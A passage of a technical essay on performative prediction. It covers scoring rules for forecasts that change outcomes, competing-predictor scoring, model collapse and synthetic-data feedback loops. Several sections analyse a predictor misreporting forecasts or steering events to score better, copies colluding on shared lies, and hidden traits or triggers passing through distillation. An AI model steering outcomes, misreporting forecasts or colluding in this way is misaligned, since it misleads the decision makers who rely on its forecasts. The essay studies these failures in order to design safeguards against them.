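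The method needs at least one accurate forecast to exist and at least two comparable outcomes. A hospital could get two such outcomes by showing doctors the same risk score for two similar patients, but an election happens only once. The correction removes only the unpredictability that would remain even with full knowledge of f. The predictor's expected loss still includes any uncertainty about what probability its forecast will produce, so it could lower that loss by steering toward situations where this uncertainty is smaller.

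Boeken and colleagues also consider forecasts for each possible policy response. An unconditional forecast of many Covid-19 infections may lead to social distancing that proves it wrong. A forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it can stay correct whatever policymakers do. This works if the forecast affects infections only through the policy and nothing else influences both the policy and infections.

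Ordinary proper scores fail here too, because a forecast can be tested only if people choose the policy it describes. Suppose one plan has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance, and a manager will choose whichever has the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to the better plan and an expected quadratic loss of 0.25. If the predictor instead gives the better plan a 20% chance, the manager chooses the worse one, so the false forecast is never tested and the expected loss falls to 0.19.

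One remedy is to reward the predictor according to how well the manager's choice turns out. Boeken and colleagues show that if the manager's options differ enough in value, adding a small proper score also makes the forecast for the chosen option accurate. This aligns the predictor's interests with the manager's, but the predictor is no longer blind to the consequences of its forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* instead proposes making several predictors compete.

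### Log loss over a large vocabulary

A language model's log loss covers its whole vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. The failures of proper scores affect such a model mainly when reinforcement learning or an outer loop uses that loss to reward or select the model.

Replacing the log loss with another proper score would not solve the problem, because the impossibility result applies whenever there are three or more outcomes. Splitting each prediction into a series of yes-or-no questions with exponential scores would not solve it either. The sum of those scores is a proper score over the whole vocabulary, so the result applies there too.

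The general error bound is also of little use for a large vocabulary. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 50% and the tokens' log probabilities have a standard deviation of 3. The bound could then be as high as about 470 times the influence. Since two probability distributions are never more than 1.41 apart, the bound would guarantee nothing unless the influence were below about 0.003. The actual error could still be much smaller.

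A model rewarded for low loss on text that it influences could also gain much more by making that text repetitive if its vocabulary is large. The expected log loss of an honest forecast is at most 0.69 for a yes-or-no question, but it is 11.5 when 100,000 tokens are equally likely.

Log loss discourages false certainty, because the loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to something that happens. In the startup example, the best report under the log score is about 0.975, whereas the quadratic score favours 0 or 1. The log score makes the forecast less overconfident but hardly reduces the steering, since the startup still ends up with a 94% chance of success.

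Boeken and colleagues' corrected loss is hard to apply to text because a long passage rarely appears twice with independently written continuations. Developers could ask two people to continue the same passage after seeing the same prediction, but this could produce only a tiny fraction of a normal training set.

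## Scoring competing predictors against each other

A single predictor whose forecast affects events can score better by making those events easier to predict. This also makes them easier to predict for a competitor forecasting the same events, so subtracting the competitor's score from the predictor's can cancel the gain. Rubi Hudson developed this idea in *Joint Scoring Rules* for people who use forecasts to choose between actions.

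### A forecast for each action

Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. As with the traffic warning that everyone obeys, no forecast can be accurate, because any forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and any other leaves it at 90%. A predictor that maximized its score would output exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering extra care, and most of these patients would die.

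Conditional prediction removes the contradiction by giving a separate forecast for each action. An honest predictor gives a 20% risk with extra care and a 90% risk without it, and both forecasts hold whatever the hospital does. But the hospital can test only the forecast for the action it takes. If the predictor falsely forecasts a 95% risk with extra care, the hospital withholds the care and the false forecast is never tested. The predictor's expected quadratic loss also falls from 0.16 to 0.09, because a 90% risk is more predictable than a 20% risk.

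Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how general the problem is. They use a log score in the earlier example of a manager choosing between plans with a 50% and a 25% chance of success. Reporting only a 20% chance for the better plan raises the predictor's expected score from −0.69 to −0.56.

They proved that no symmetric scoring rule for a single predictor guarantees the best choice when the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify which outcomes are good. Rules that reward good outcomes can avoid the problem. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014) that a decision maker who maximises expected value can pay a single expert to recommend the best action. But somebody must measure how good the result was, and Hudson warns that this can fail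 if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or can report.

### Choosing at random

Another remedy keeps the scoring rule symmetric but makes the decision partly random. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give every action some chance of selection and divide the predictor's score by the probability of the action taken. If d_a is the probability of action a and s(p_a) is the expected score of the forecast for it, the overall expected score is

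Σ d_a × s(p_a)/d_a = Σ s(p_a)

The probabilities cancel, so the predictor gains nothing by changing them and does best by forecasting every action honestly. Chen and colleagues also prove that honesty can be the unique best strategy for every action only if every action has a positive probability.

The decision maker must therefore sometimes take an action that looks bad. If the hospital withheld extra care from a random 1% of 10,000 such patients, 100 would go without it, causing about 70 extra deaths. Choosing such actions less often makes the payments more extreme, because the payment for a forecast tested 1% of the time is multiplied by 100. If the largest payment before this adjustment is $10 and the decision maker can pay at most $1,000, every action needs at least a 1% chance of being chosen. Hudson adds that in AI training, very small probabilities require very large amounts of data.

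People may also refuse to follow the random choice. Chen and colleagues describe a manager who would have to risk hiring the slower of two developers, and call this "simply not credible behavior". According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), using market-like forecasts to make real decisions still seems to be a hard problem.

### Subtracting the competitors' average

Hudson's rule lets the decision maker always take the best action. With n predictors, predictor i receives

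S_i = s(p_{i,a}) − [1/(n−1)] Σ_{j≠i} s(p_{j,a})

where a is the action taken. Each predictor gets its own score minus the average of the others' scores, so the results always add up to zero. If the predictors disagree about an action, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for it.

The table applies this to the hospital. Both predictors correctly forecast a 90% risk without extra care, but either may misreport the risk with extra care.

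| A's forecast with extra care | B's forecast with extra care | Hospital's choice | A's loss | B's loss | A's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Extra care | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 95% | 20% | Extra care | 0.72 | 0.16 | −0.56 |
| 20% | 95% | Extra care | 0.16 | 0.72 | +0.56 |
| 95% | 95% | No extra care | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

When both predictors lie, each has a lower loss than when both are honest, but the subtraction cancels this improvement. Either one could then gain 0.56 by telling the truth, since the hospital would believe the lower risk and provide the care. The subtraction also removes any reason to make events less predictable, because that would hurt both predictors equally.

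The main theorem assumes at least two predictors that all know the true probabilities. It describes equilibria, which are sets of forecasts where no predictor can gain by changing only its own. Honest forecasting by every predictor is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and receives honest forecasts for it. Forecasts for the other actions may be wrong, but lying about them brings no benefit. A very large lie is risky because a competitor could make that action look attractive enough for the decision maker to choose it, which would expose the lie.

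A decision maker may not want to believe only the most favourable forecast and ignore the rest. Hudson proves that averaging the forecasts also works with two predictors if the decision maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more, one honest predictor may be unable to shift the average enough to correct the others. A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for several actions can choose randomly among the acceptable actions and never has to try a catastrophic one.

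By the uniqueness theorem, a symmetric scoring rule can achieve these results only if it has this zero-sum form. The published version of *Joint Scoring Rules* also allows an added term that depends only on the other predictors' forecasts. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in. The theorem doesn't rule out asymmetric methods. For example, developers could reward one predictor for recommending actions that turn out well and give another an ordinary proper score for forecasting the results of the recommended action. That would work even if the two predictors had different information, but someone would again have to measure how good the results were.

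### Searching many actions

If an action is described too broadly, a predictor can still influence how it is carried out. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without specifying the meals. A predictor could forecast that the diner won't enjoy the food at one restaurant, which might lead the diner to order something cheap there. Listing every dish as a separate action removes this influence but makes the list of actions very long.

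The decision maker can search such a list by repeatedly splitting it in half. At each step, the predictors forecast what will happen if the search continues in each half, and the decision maker keeps the half with the better forecast. The search needs 10 comparisons for 1,024 actions and 20 for about a million. Hudson proves that the predictors have no reason to mislead the decision maker, even though their early forecasts affect which questions they are asked later. The proof requires that they receive no fixed bonus on top of the zero-sum score.

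In principle, a single comparison is enough. A predictor first forecasts which action the decision maker will eventually choose, and the competing predictors then compare that action with all the others as a group. In equilibrium the forecast is right, so the search ends after that comparison.

Describing actions in detail is not always enough, because Boeken and colleagues also require that the forecast affect the outcome only through the action, and this may not hold. For example, if a patient hears a frightening forecast and refuses food, the forecast could affect survival even if the hospital's treatment stayed the same.

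### The experiment with eight actions

Hudson tested the rule in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated user with random preferences usually chose actions that looked good given the forecasts, but sometimes chose others. To create a strong incentive to steer, Hudson let gradients pass through the user's choice, so training could reward a forecast for changing the decision.

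One group of models trained without any countermeasure. Another trained against a detached copy of its own predictions, which the code treated as constant. In the third group, each model used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, to make two slightly different predictions. Each prediction competed against the other, which the code held constant during the update.

Without a countermeasure, the models became the most accurate about the actions the user chose, because they steered the user toward predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's utility (how much the user liked the results) stopped improving. Errors also reinforced themselves. The worse a model's forecast for an action, the more it gained by keeping the user from choosing it, and training discouraged corrections that would make the action more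 attractive. Both zero-sum methods kept improving accuracy across all actions and reached higher utility.

A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Training against an identical detached copy worked about as well as removing the gradient through the user's choice, which is a stop-gradient. The mathematics explains why. If d_a is the probability that the user chooses action a, s_a the model's score and c_a the copy's score, the gradient is

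Σ d_a ∇s_a + Σ (s_a − c_a) ∇d_a

The second sum rewards the model for changing the user's choice. When the copy makes identical predictions, s_a equals c_a and the sum is zero. The remaining gradient is the same as with a stop-gradient.

The dropout version removed steering faster and more completely than the stop-gradient did, and it raised the user's utility more. These differences were statistically significant, but those between the two zero-sum methods were not. Hudson speculates that small disagreements help because the more accurate prediction about an action gains if the user chooses that action, which pushes the model to correct neglected forecasts. The results changed little when Hudson used the quadratic score, averaged the forecasts or first trained the models on historical data.

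These experiments tested the rule only where the incentive came through gradients. They did not test it with reinforcement learning or an outer loop, where a stop-gradient fails and competition might therefore be more useful. An identical copy would be useless as a competitor in those settings, because the model's final score would be zero whatever it predicted.

### Predictors with different information

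The main theorem assumes that the predictors know the same things. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the predictors' knowledge differs. A manager uses a market to decide which of two developers to hire, and the market pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing the project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert knows that A's true chance is 70%. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also claims that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for correcting A's forecast.

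Hudson's decision rule blocks this lie, because the manager would still believe the competitor's 80% for B. But another lie works if the competitor is wrong enough. If the competitor gives A only 50%, the better-informed predictor can claim 81% for A, so that the manager hires A, the worse choice. Its forecast is off by 11 percentage points and its competitor's by 20, so it gains about 0.028 under the quadratic score.

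Believing the most favourable forecast can also lead to a bad choice even when no predictor lies. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company chooses between solar and wind power. One predictor correctly gives solar a one-third chance of making a profit, while its competitor mistakenly gives it two thirds. Both correctly give wind two fifths. The company believes the higher forecast for solar and invests in it, although wind is more likely to make a profit. The accurate predictor then outscores its competitor, so it has no incentive to prevent the mistake.

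Using two copies of one model makes large differences in knowledge less likely. The dropout predictions also disagreed without causing dishonesty, but those disagreements came from random noise in the network, not from one predictor knowing something the other didn't. Hudson lists relaxing the shared-information assumption as future work.

### Collusion between copies

Two predictors can't both raise their zero-sum scores by colluding, because the total is always zero, but they can collude without lowering their scores. In the hospital example, both score zero whether they are both honest or both lie. If they shared a goal that the hospital's decision would serve, such as saving money on care, they could lie together to pursue it. Either could gain 0.56 by being honest while the other lied, so training that sampled honest forecasts would tend to break up the collusion. After training, there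 might be no reward for breaking it up.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues that random choice can't restore honesty when a predictor has a stake in the decision that doesn't come from the score. Zero-sum scoring has the same limit, because it cancels only the stake that the score creates.

A model might also expect its copy to make the same forecast, and conclude that it will score zero whatever it says. That would remove its incentive to be honest as well as its incentive to steer the outcome. Hudson's proof avoids this by treating each predictor's forecast as a separate choice, with the others held fixed. The theorem also describes only equilibria, and doesn't show that training will reach one.

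### When effects return through later training data

A language model rarely influences later text through a single decision that somebody could name in advance. When there is one, such as whether to publish a forecast, developers can treat each possible publication as an action. In the bank example, competing predictors could forecast the chance of a run after each possible publication, and the developers would then publish a forecast of 0.1.

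Competition can also work without a list of actions. Suppose that one predictor publishes a forecast p and a hidden competitor sees it before making its own. If f(p) is the resulting probability, the competitor's best forecast is f(p), and the publisher's expected zero-sum score under the quadratic rule is

−(p − f(p))²

Like Boeken and colleagues' corrected loss, this approach removes the gain from exaggerating but gives the publisher no reason to prefer one fixed point over another. In the bank example, whether the bank survives therefore depends on something other than the score.

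Scoring predictors against each other removes the incentive to influence later data only if both predictors face the same data. In Krueger and colleagues' supervised test, steering raises a learner's loss by 0.25 now and lowers it by σ² in the next round. A competitor predicting the same targets also gets the σ² reduction. The steering learner therefore ends up with a loss 0.25 higher than its competitor's, and an outer loop that keeps the winner of each pair will reject it. But if developers compare average losses between pairs, they will favour a pair that contains a steering learner, because both members benefit from the easier data.

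Text is harder to handle because a model may predict its own writing better than a competitor can. Suppose the model's loss on its own text is 0.3 nats per token lower than the competitor's, and the two are otherwise equal. If the model's text makes up 10% of the later data, its average advantage is 0.03 nats per token; at 20%, it is 0.06. Zero-sum scoring would then reward the model for spreading its own style. Using an identical copy as the competitor would remove this advantage, but the two would also score the same on everything else.

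Better records could help in narrower settings. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) shows that a single round of retraining can produce an accurate conditional forecast that further retraining won't change. This requires a score corrected to remove the reward for predictability. The forecast must also affect outcomes only through a recorded response, and every response must have some chance of occurring. A hospital could record which treatment followed each forecast, but nobody keeps such records for the millions of people whose writing a chatbot may influence.

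Developers could train predictors on invented decisions instead of real ones, with simpler AI systems acting as the decision makers. This would provide far more examples, but a predictor might learn to forecast honestly only in situations that resemble the invented ones.

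## Keeping myopia while training on synthetic data

Developers now deliberately add trillions of tokens of model-written text to their training data, although avoiding such text would be the simplest way to keep a predictor consequence-blind. Training on most of this text doesn't encourage a model to steer outcomes through its predictions. The main risk comes from how developers choose which of a model's outputs to keep.

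### How developers use model-written text

Much synthetic data begins as human writing. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens. The data prepared for it included more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of which were web text rephrased by a model. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes training only on synthetic data.

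Later in training, models often learn from their own answers. In rejection sampling, developers sample many answers from a model and fine-tune on the best. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this one of the most widely used and least documented methods for training on preferences. The technical report *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a case in which developers trained a model by reinforcement learning, sampled solutions from it and kept about a million that had correct final answers and passed other checks. They then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these solutions and began a second round of reinforcement learning.

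In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) expect records of real conversations to grow in value as generated text fills the web. But a conversation log depends on the model far more directly than an ordinary web page does.

The table shows where each method could let a model's outputs affect its own later loss or its chance of selection. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token.

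| Method | Who writes the text | Can the model's outputs affect its own later loss or selection? |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased web text | A rewriting model, from existing pages | No, if the rewriting model stays fixed |
| Distillation | The teacher | No, if the teacher stays fixed |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Yes, if the code credits early tokens for the grades of later ones |
| Filtered solutions | The model itself | Yes, through the filter |
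| Reinforcement learning | The model itself | Yes, through the reward |
| Logged conversations | The model and its users | Yes, through users' replies and the choice of which conversations to keep |

The answers for rephrasing and ordinary distillation hold within one training run. Developers create an outer loop if they use an earlier version of the model as the rewriter or teacher and choose that version based on its results in deployment.

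### Filtering by outcome rewards influence

At the first step, fine-tuning on filtered answers has the same gradient as reinforcement learning. It still looks like ordinary prediction, because the model only learns to assign higher probability to existing text.

Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y. Let r(y) be 1 if the developer would keep the answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is

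J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) r(y)

and its gradient is

∇J(θ) = E_θ[r(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]

where E_θ averages over answers from the model with weights θ. Now suppose the developer samples answers from the current weights, θ₀, discards those with r(y) = 0 and minimises −log π_θ(y) on the rest. Averaged over all the answers drawn, the gradient of this loss is

−E_θ₀[r(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]

Training starts at θ = θ₀, where the gradient of the loss equals −∇J(θ₀), so lowering the loss raises the expected reward J. Averaging over only the kept answers makes the step longer but doesn't change its direction. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) gives the general forms of both gradients.

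If r(y) depends on what happens after people see the answer, J also includes the answer's influence on events. Suppose a bank publishes a model's predictions, each either "run" or "no run". A "run" prediction comes true 90% of the time because publishing it frightens depositors, while a "no run" prediction comes true 70% of the time. The model starts by predicting a run 10% of the time. After each round, the developer keeps the predictions that came true and retrains the model on them.

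Each round multiplies the odds of predicting a run by 0.9/0.7. The share of such predictions rises to 28% after five rounds, 58% after ten and 94% after twenty. Filtering has favoured the prediction that causes bank runs because it comes true more often. A stop-gradient would not help, since the training code already treats the kept text as constant.

A filter is harmless in this respect if it depends only on the question, because r is then the same for every answer to a given question and the average gradient is zero, as it is for the corruption term in decoupled approval. The average gradient is also zero when developers keep every answer, which leaves only random error from the finite sample.

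### How strong the filtered signal is

After the first step, fine-tuning continues to use answers from the old weights, while reinforcement learning samples new ones from the updated weights. Reinforcement learning also uses wrong answers, which the filter removes before fine-tuning.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) measured the difference using a 4-billion-parameter model and counting problems with exact answers. The reinforcement-learning method was GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. The table gives accuracy on new problems after training on the same 73 questions.

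| Training method | Times the sampling model changed or was refreshed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 67.3% |
| One filtered batch | None | 66.9% |
| Filtered batches in three rounds | 3 | 70.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 300 | 77.8% |

The single filtered batch did not improve accuracy, even though Chaudhry tuned its settings but not those for reinforcement learning. Three rounds closed about 30% of the gap. On two other sets of questions, where both methods used the same number of sampled answers, reinforcement learning led by 8.4 and 9.2 percentage points.

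These results come from one kind of problem and one base model. They suggest that one filtered batch would give only a weak incentive to steer but also little of the improvement developers want. Repeating the process increases both the incentive and the improvement.

### When users do the filtering

Users' choices can filter synthetic data even when developers don't. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB includes only these enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) proves that repeated training on outputs chosen this way maximises whatever reward describes the users' tastes.

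If users choose from very many candidates, an output x with reward r(x) changes in probability from one round to the next by

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) e^{r(x)} / E[e^{r}]

After t rounds, the probability of an output x is proportional to p₀(x)e^{t·r(x)}, where p₀(x) is its probability under the starting model and r(x) is its reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback reaches the same result when its penalty for moving away from the starting model has a weight of 1/t. If one output's reward is 1 higher than another's, ten rounds multiply its probability relative to the other's by about 22,000. With only four candidates, the change is slower because no output can become more than four times as common in one round.

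Mixing in other data limits this effect. In the bank example, suppose that half of each round's training data comes from human forecasters who predict a run 10% of the time. The model then settles at predicting a run 13% of the time, instead of approaching 100%. If only a tenth of the data comes from those forecasters, it settles at 62%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing in real data keeps the model near its starting point, but that its expected reward still ends up higher than it started.

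Users' tastes may also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which people come to like what the model shows them. When training uses only outputs that users picked, whichever output has an early advantage eventually takes over. With enough reference data from outside the loop, the system instead reaches the same result from any starting point. Such data protects against chance early advantages better than against deliberate manipulation. In image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model when someone chose pictures to mislead it.

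People post the model outputs they like and delete the rest, so a developer who scrapes the web trains on a filtered sample of its model's outputs. This selection would remain even if the developer removed its own filter.

### Model collapse

Without any filter, the main danger is model collapse. According to Shumailov and colleagues, rare content disappears first. If a phrase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each sample, a dataset of 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model trained only on a dataset without the phrase would not learn to produce it.

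Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text produced by the previous one. The first model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss, was 34. Later generations' perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher (worse) when the researchers kept none of the original text, but only slightly higher when they kept a random 10% of it.

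Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers rarely throw old data away. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on children's stories, over several generations. The loss on real stories rose when each generation's text replaced the previous dataset, but stayed the same or fell when they added the new text to everything collected so far.

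A simple linear model helps to explain the difference. Each generation adds some random error to the data it produces. If the next model trains only on those data, it inherits the full error, and the errors add up without limit. If data accumulate, the i-th dataset makes up only about 1/i of the total, so its error adds about 1/i² to the expected squared error. The sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …

never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The error therefore stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow.

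Later papers mostly support this result but differ on how far it extends. *Collapse or Thrive* confirms that full replacement causes collapse in all three settings it tested. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies how small the real share can become in a simple Gaussian model. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports an argument that accumulation only delays collapse, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own image models still got slowly worse. Either way, total collapse is probably many generations away. In a simple model from *Position* (2025), the expected number of generations before it happens grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and language models' datasets are enormous.

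Developers could also try to prevent collapse by filtering the synthetic data, but the kind of filter matters. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) trained a programming model on its own code for five rounds, and the model's score on a standard test fell from 45% to 5%. When only programs that compiled were kept, the score still fell to 10%, and a filter for code quality did no better. Accuracy rose slightly over Chaudhry's three rounds, in which the filter checked that answers were correct. The tasks and models differ, but filters that check results seem to protect quality best. The trade-off is that such filters also act as a reward.

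### Text that becomes more predictable without a reward

A model's loss on its own text can fall over generations even if nobody rewards it for being predictable. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) trained five small models only on their own output for eleven generations. For GPT-2, the smallest, perplexity on its own text fell from 41.2 to 13.1, which is a drop in loss from 3.72 to 2.57 nats per token.

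The style of GPT-2's output also changed. Connecting words such as "however" more than doubled and hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44%, while passive constructions fell by 56% and question marks by 92%. Liu proposes that structures requiring more nested grammatical relations die out faster. Across the five models, this explains roughly 29% of the variation in how quickly features grew or declined. Individual features varied widely, and the drop in question marks is probably exaggerated because every prompt began a statement. When Liu trained GPT-2 on fresh human text instead, the pattern disappeared.

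Part of the cause may be how the models sampled their text. Developers often use a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even likelier. At temperature T, a token with probability p appears in proportion to

p^{1/T} = p · e^{(1/T − 1) log p}

This has the same form as Ferbach and colleagues' formula, with a reward of (1/T − 1) log p. Training on low-temperature samples therefore acts like a small reward for predictability. At Liu's temperature of 0.9, a model that gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would choose the first 61% of the time after one round, 76% after ten and 97% after twenty. Liu also excluded unlikely tokens, which adds to the effect. In a shorter test without these sampling settings, connecting words and hedges no longer became more common overall, though complex structures still declined fastest.

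If a model's text becomes easier to predict after several generations, the cause could be random loss, the sampling settings or a learned tendency to steer. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need a comparison model trained on the same amount of unfiltered text, sampled at temperature 1.

### How bias grows

Like the classifier in Glickman and Sharot's study, a model that always picks the most likely label can amplify a bias in its data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) examines how this affects later training when the model's labels are added to the dataset. Suppose two thirds of the women in a set of hospital photos are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the photos shows which is which. The model will label every woman a nurse, so if it labels half of the next dataset, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that samples labels in proportion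 to their probabilities keeps the share at 67%.

They also prove a limit on the total bias. In each round, people add m new examples and the model adds k. If training never shifts the bias by more than δ from that of its training data, the bias can never move further from its original level than

δ(m + k)/m

With a δ of one percentage point, the limit is two points if people supply half of the new data and ten points if they supply a tenth. In Taori and Hashimoto's language experiments, toxicity and repetition grew over time, but generating text by sampling was much more stable than searching for the most likely text.

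The limit covers drift in the labels but not a model that steers people toward different questions, because it assumes that the model's answers never change what people ask. Ordinary tests may miss the early signs of drift. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) trained models repeatedly on synthetic text and measured how accurately they identified men's and women's occupations from biographies. The accuracy gap between men and women generally widened before scores on a general-knowledge test fell significantly.

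### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Inspecting synthetic text may not reveal everything a model will learn from it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They remove every answer that contains anything other than numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student sometimes says "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

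This can happen if the teacher and student started from the same weights. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from that starting point by a small amount Δ, and that this changes its outputs on the training prompts by MΔ, where M measures how sensitive each output is to each weight. A gradient step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights by ηMᵀMΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and Δ is

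η|MΔ|²

which can't be negative. Whatever the prompts are about, the step moves the student toward the teacher or at right angles to it. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that this argument doesn't say how much of a trait will transfer.

How much of a trait transfers seems to depend heavily on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues found transfer with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, but not when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when the researchers removed the instructions. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different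 models than within the same one.

More serious traits can also transfer from teacher to student. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that students picked up unsafe habits from records of a teacher's actions even after researchers had cleaned the records. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) examines a hidden trigger that changes when a model refuses requests. The trigger transferred weakly or not at all through sampled text, but could transfer substantially when the student saw the teacher's full probabilities for every token.

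It is not known whether a tendency to steer would transfer in this way. The conditions for it can arise in practice, since developers often use a model trained by reinforcement learning to write solutions for a fresh copy of its base model. Developers should be able to reduce the risk by using a teacher with a different starting point, training all the weights, or passing on only sampled text.

### Four compromises

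Developers can generate all the synthetic data with a frozen teacher, a model whose weights never change. The student's outputs then can't affect the text it learns from, so it gains nothing within that run by trying to steer that text. The teacher should predate the student's deployment, and developers should not choose a teacher based on results that the teacher's own outputs influenced.

The drawback of a frozen teacher is that the student depends on its ability. *RISE* identifies teacher quality as the main limit on on-policy distillation and proposes building a stronger teacher by extrapolating from the model's own reinforcement learning. The new teacher would carry forward whatever that training had rewarded, restoring much of what freezing the teacher was meant to exclude. In Chaudhry's experiment, a student trained on one filtered batch of the original model's outputs ended up 10.9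 percentage points behind reinforcement learning. A teacher stronger than the student would probably reduce this gap.

Freezing one teacher may not be enough if it learned from other models in a loop. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes networks of models that train on one another's outputs, where a model can collapse even with plenty of natural data.

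Developers can keep using reinforcement learning, with its full benefit, on tasks that have checkable answers and no outside effects. A mathematics problem has the same answer whatever the model writes, so rewarding correct answers gives the model no reason to influence people or later data, provided that it can't tamper with the checker. In Chaudhry's tests on a mixed set of problems, a reward for correctness raised accuracy from 67.3% to 78.8%, while a random reward lowered it to 47.7%.

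The benefit may not extend to subjects without a reliable checker, such as most questions about politics or personal advice. Reinforcement learning also trains the model to choose answers for their results, so after deployment the model might choose answers for their effects on people. Methods such as MONA limit how far in the future the rewarded results can be, but they don't rule this out.

Developers can add forecasting to the list if they use only questions that had resolved before the model answered. But they should not train the model only on its forecasts that proved right, because this can make it overconfident even though it can't affect the events it forecasts. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening and the model says "yes" 30% of the time. Only 16% of its correct answers are "yes", so one round of training on them lowers its forecast to 16%, and a second lowers it to 7%.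 Training the model on the outcomes themselves, or with a proper scoring rule, avoids this.

**Selection blind to deployment results.** Developers can allow synthetic data but choose checkpoints, filters and data mixtures only by tests that the model's deployed outputs could not have affected. This extends a rule from fixed-dataset training to the whole process of building a model. It excludes user ratings, public comparisons of two versions, and less obvious choices such as collecting new training questions from conversations that users enjoyed.

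Products that rely more on user feedback would lose more performance. A model for solving equations might lose very little, while a chatbot could become worse at identifying what its users want. Developers could still use deployment results to detect dangerous failures and withdraw a model. But if they repeatedly withdraw versions and keep whichever one causes no complaints, they are again selecting by deployment results, and may favour a model that is good at avoiding complaints.

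Developers could train agents by reinforcement learning while keeping a separate predictor that learns only from human text, measurements, and a frozen model's rephrasings of both. Agents could consult the predictor, but their outputs and successes would never enter its training data. Because traits can pass from one model to another through innocent-looking text, this rule should cover even an agent's correct mathematics solutions, and the agents and the predictor should preferably start from different weights.

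This compromise keeps the agents' abilities intact, but developers have to pay for two models. The predictor may also fall behind on difficult reasoning, where developers rely heavily on solutions from models trained by reinforcement learning. If developers reward agents based on the predictor's probabilities, the agents will learn to exploit its mistakes. Retraining the predictor on examples of that exploitation would fix some of the mistakes but break the one-way rule, because those examples are the agents' outputs.
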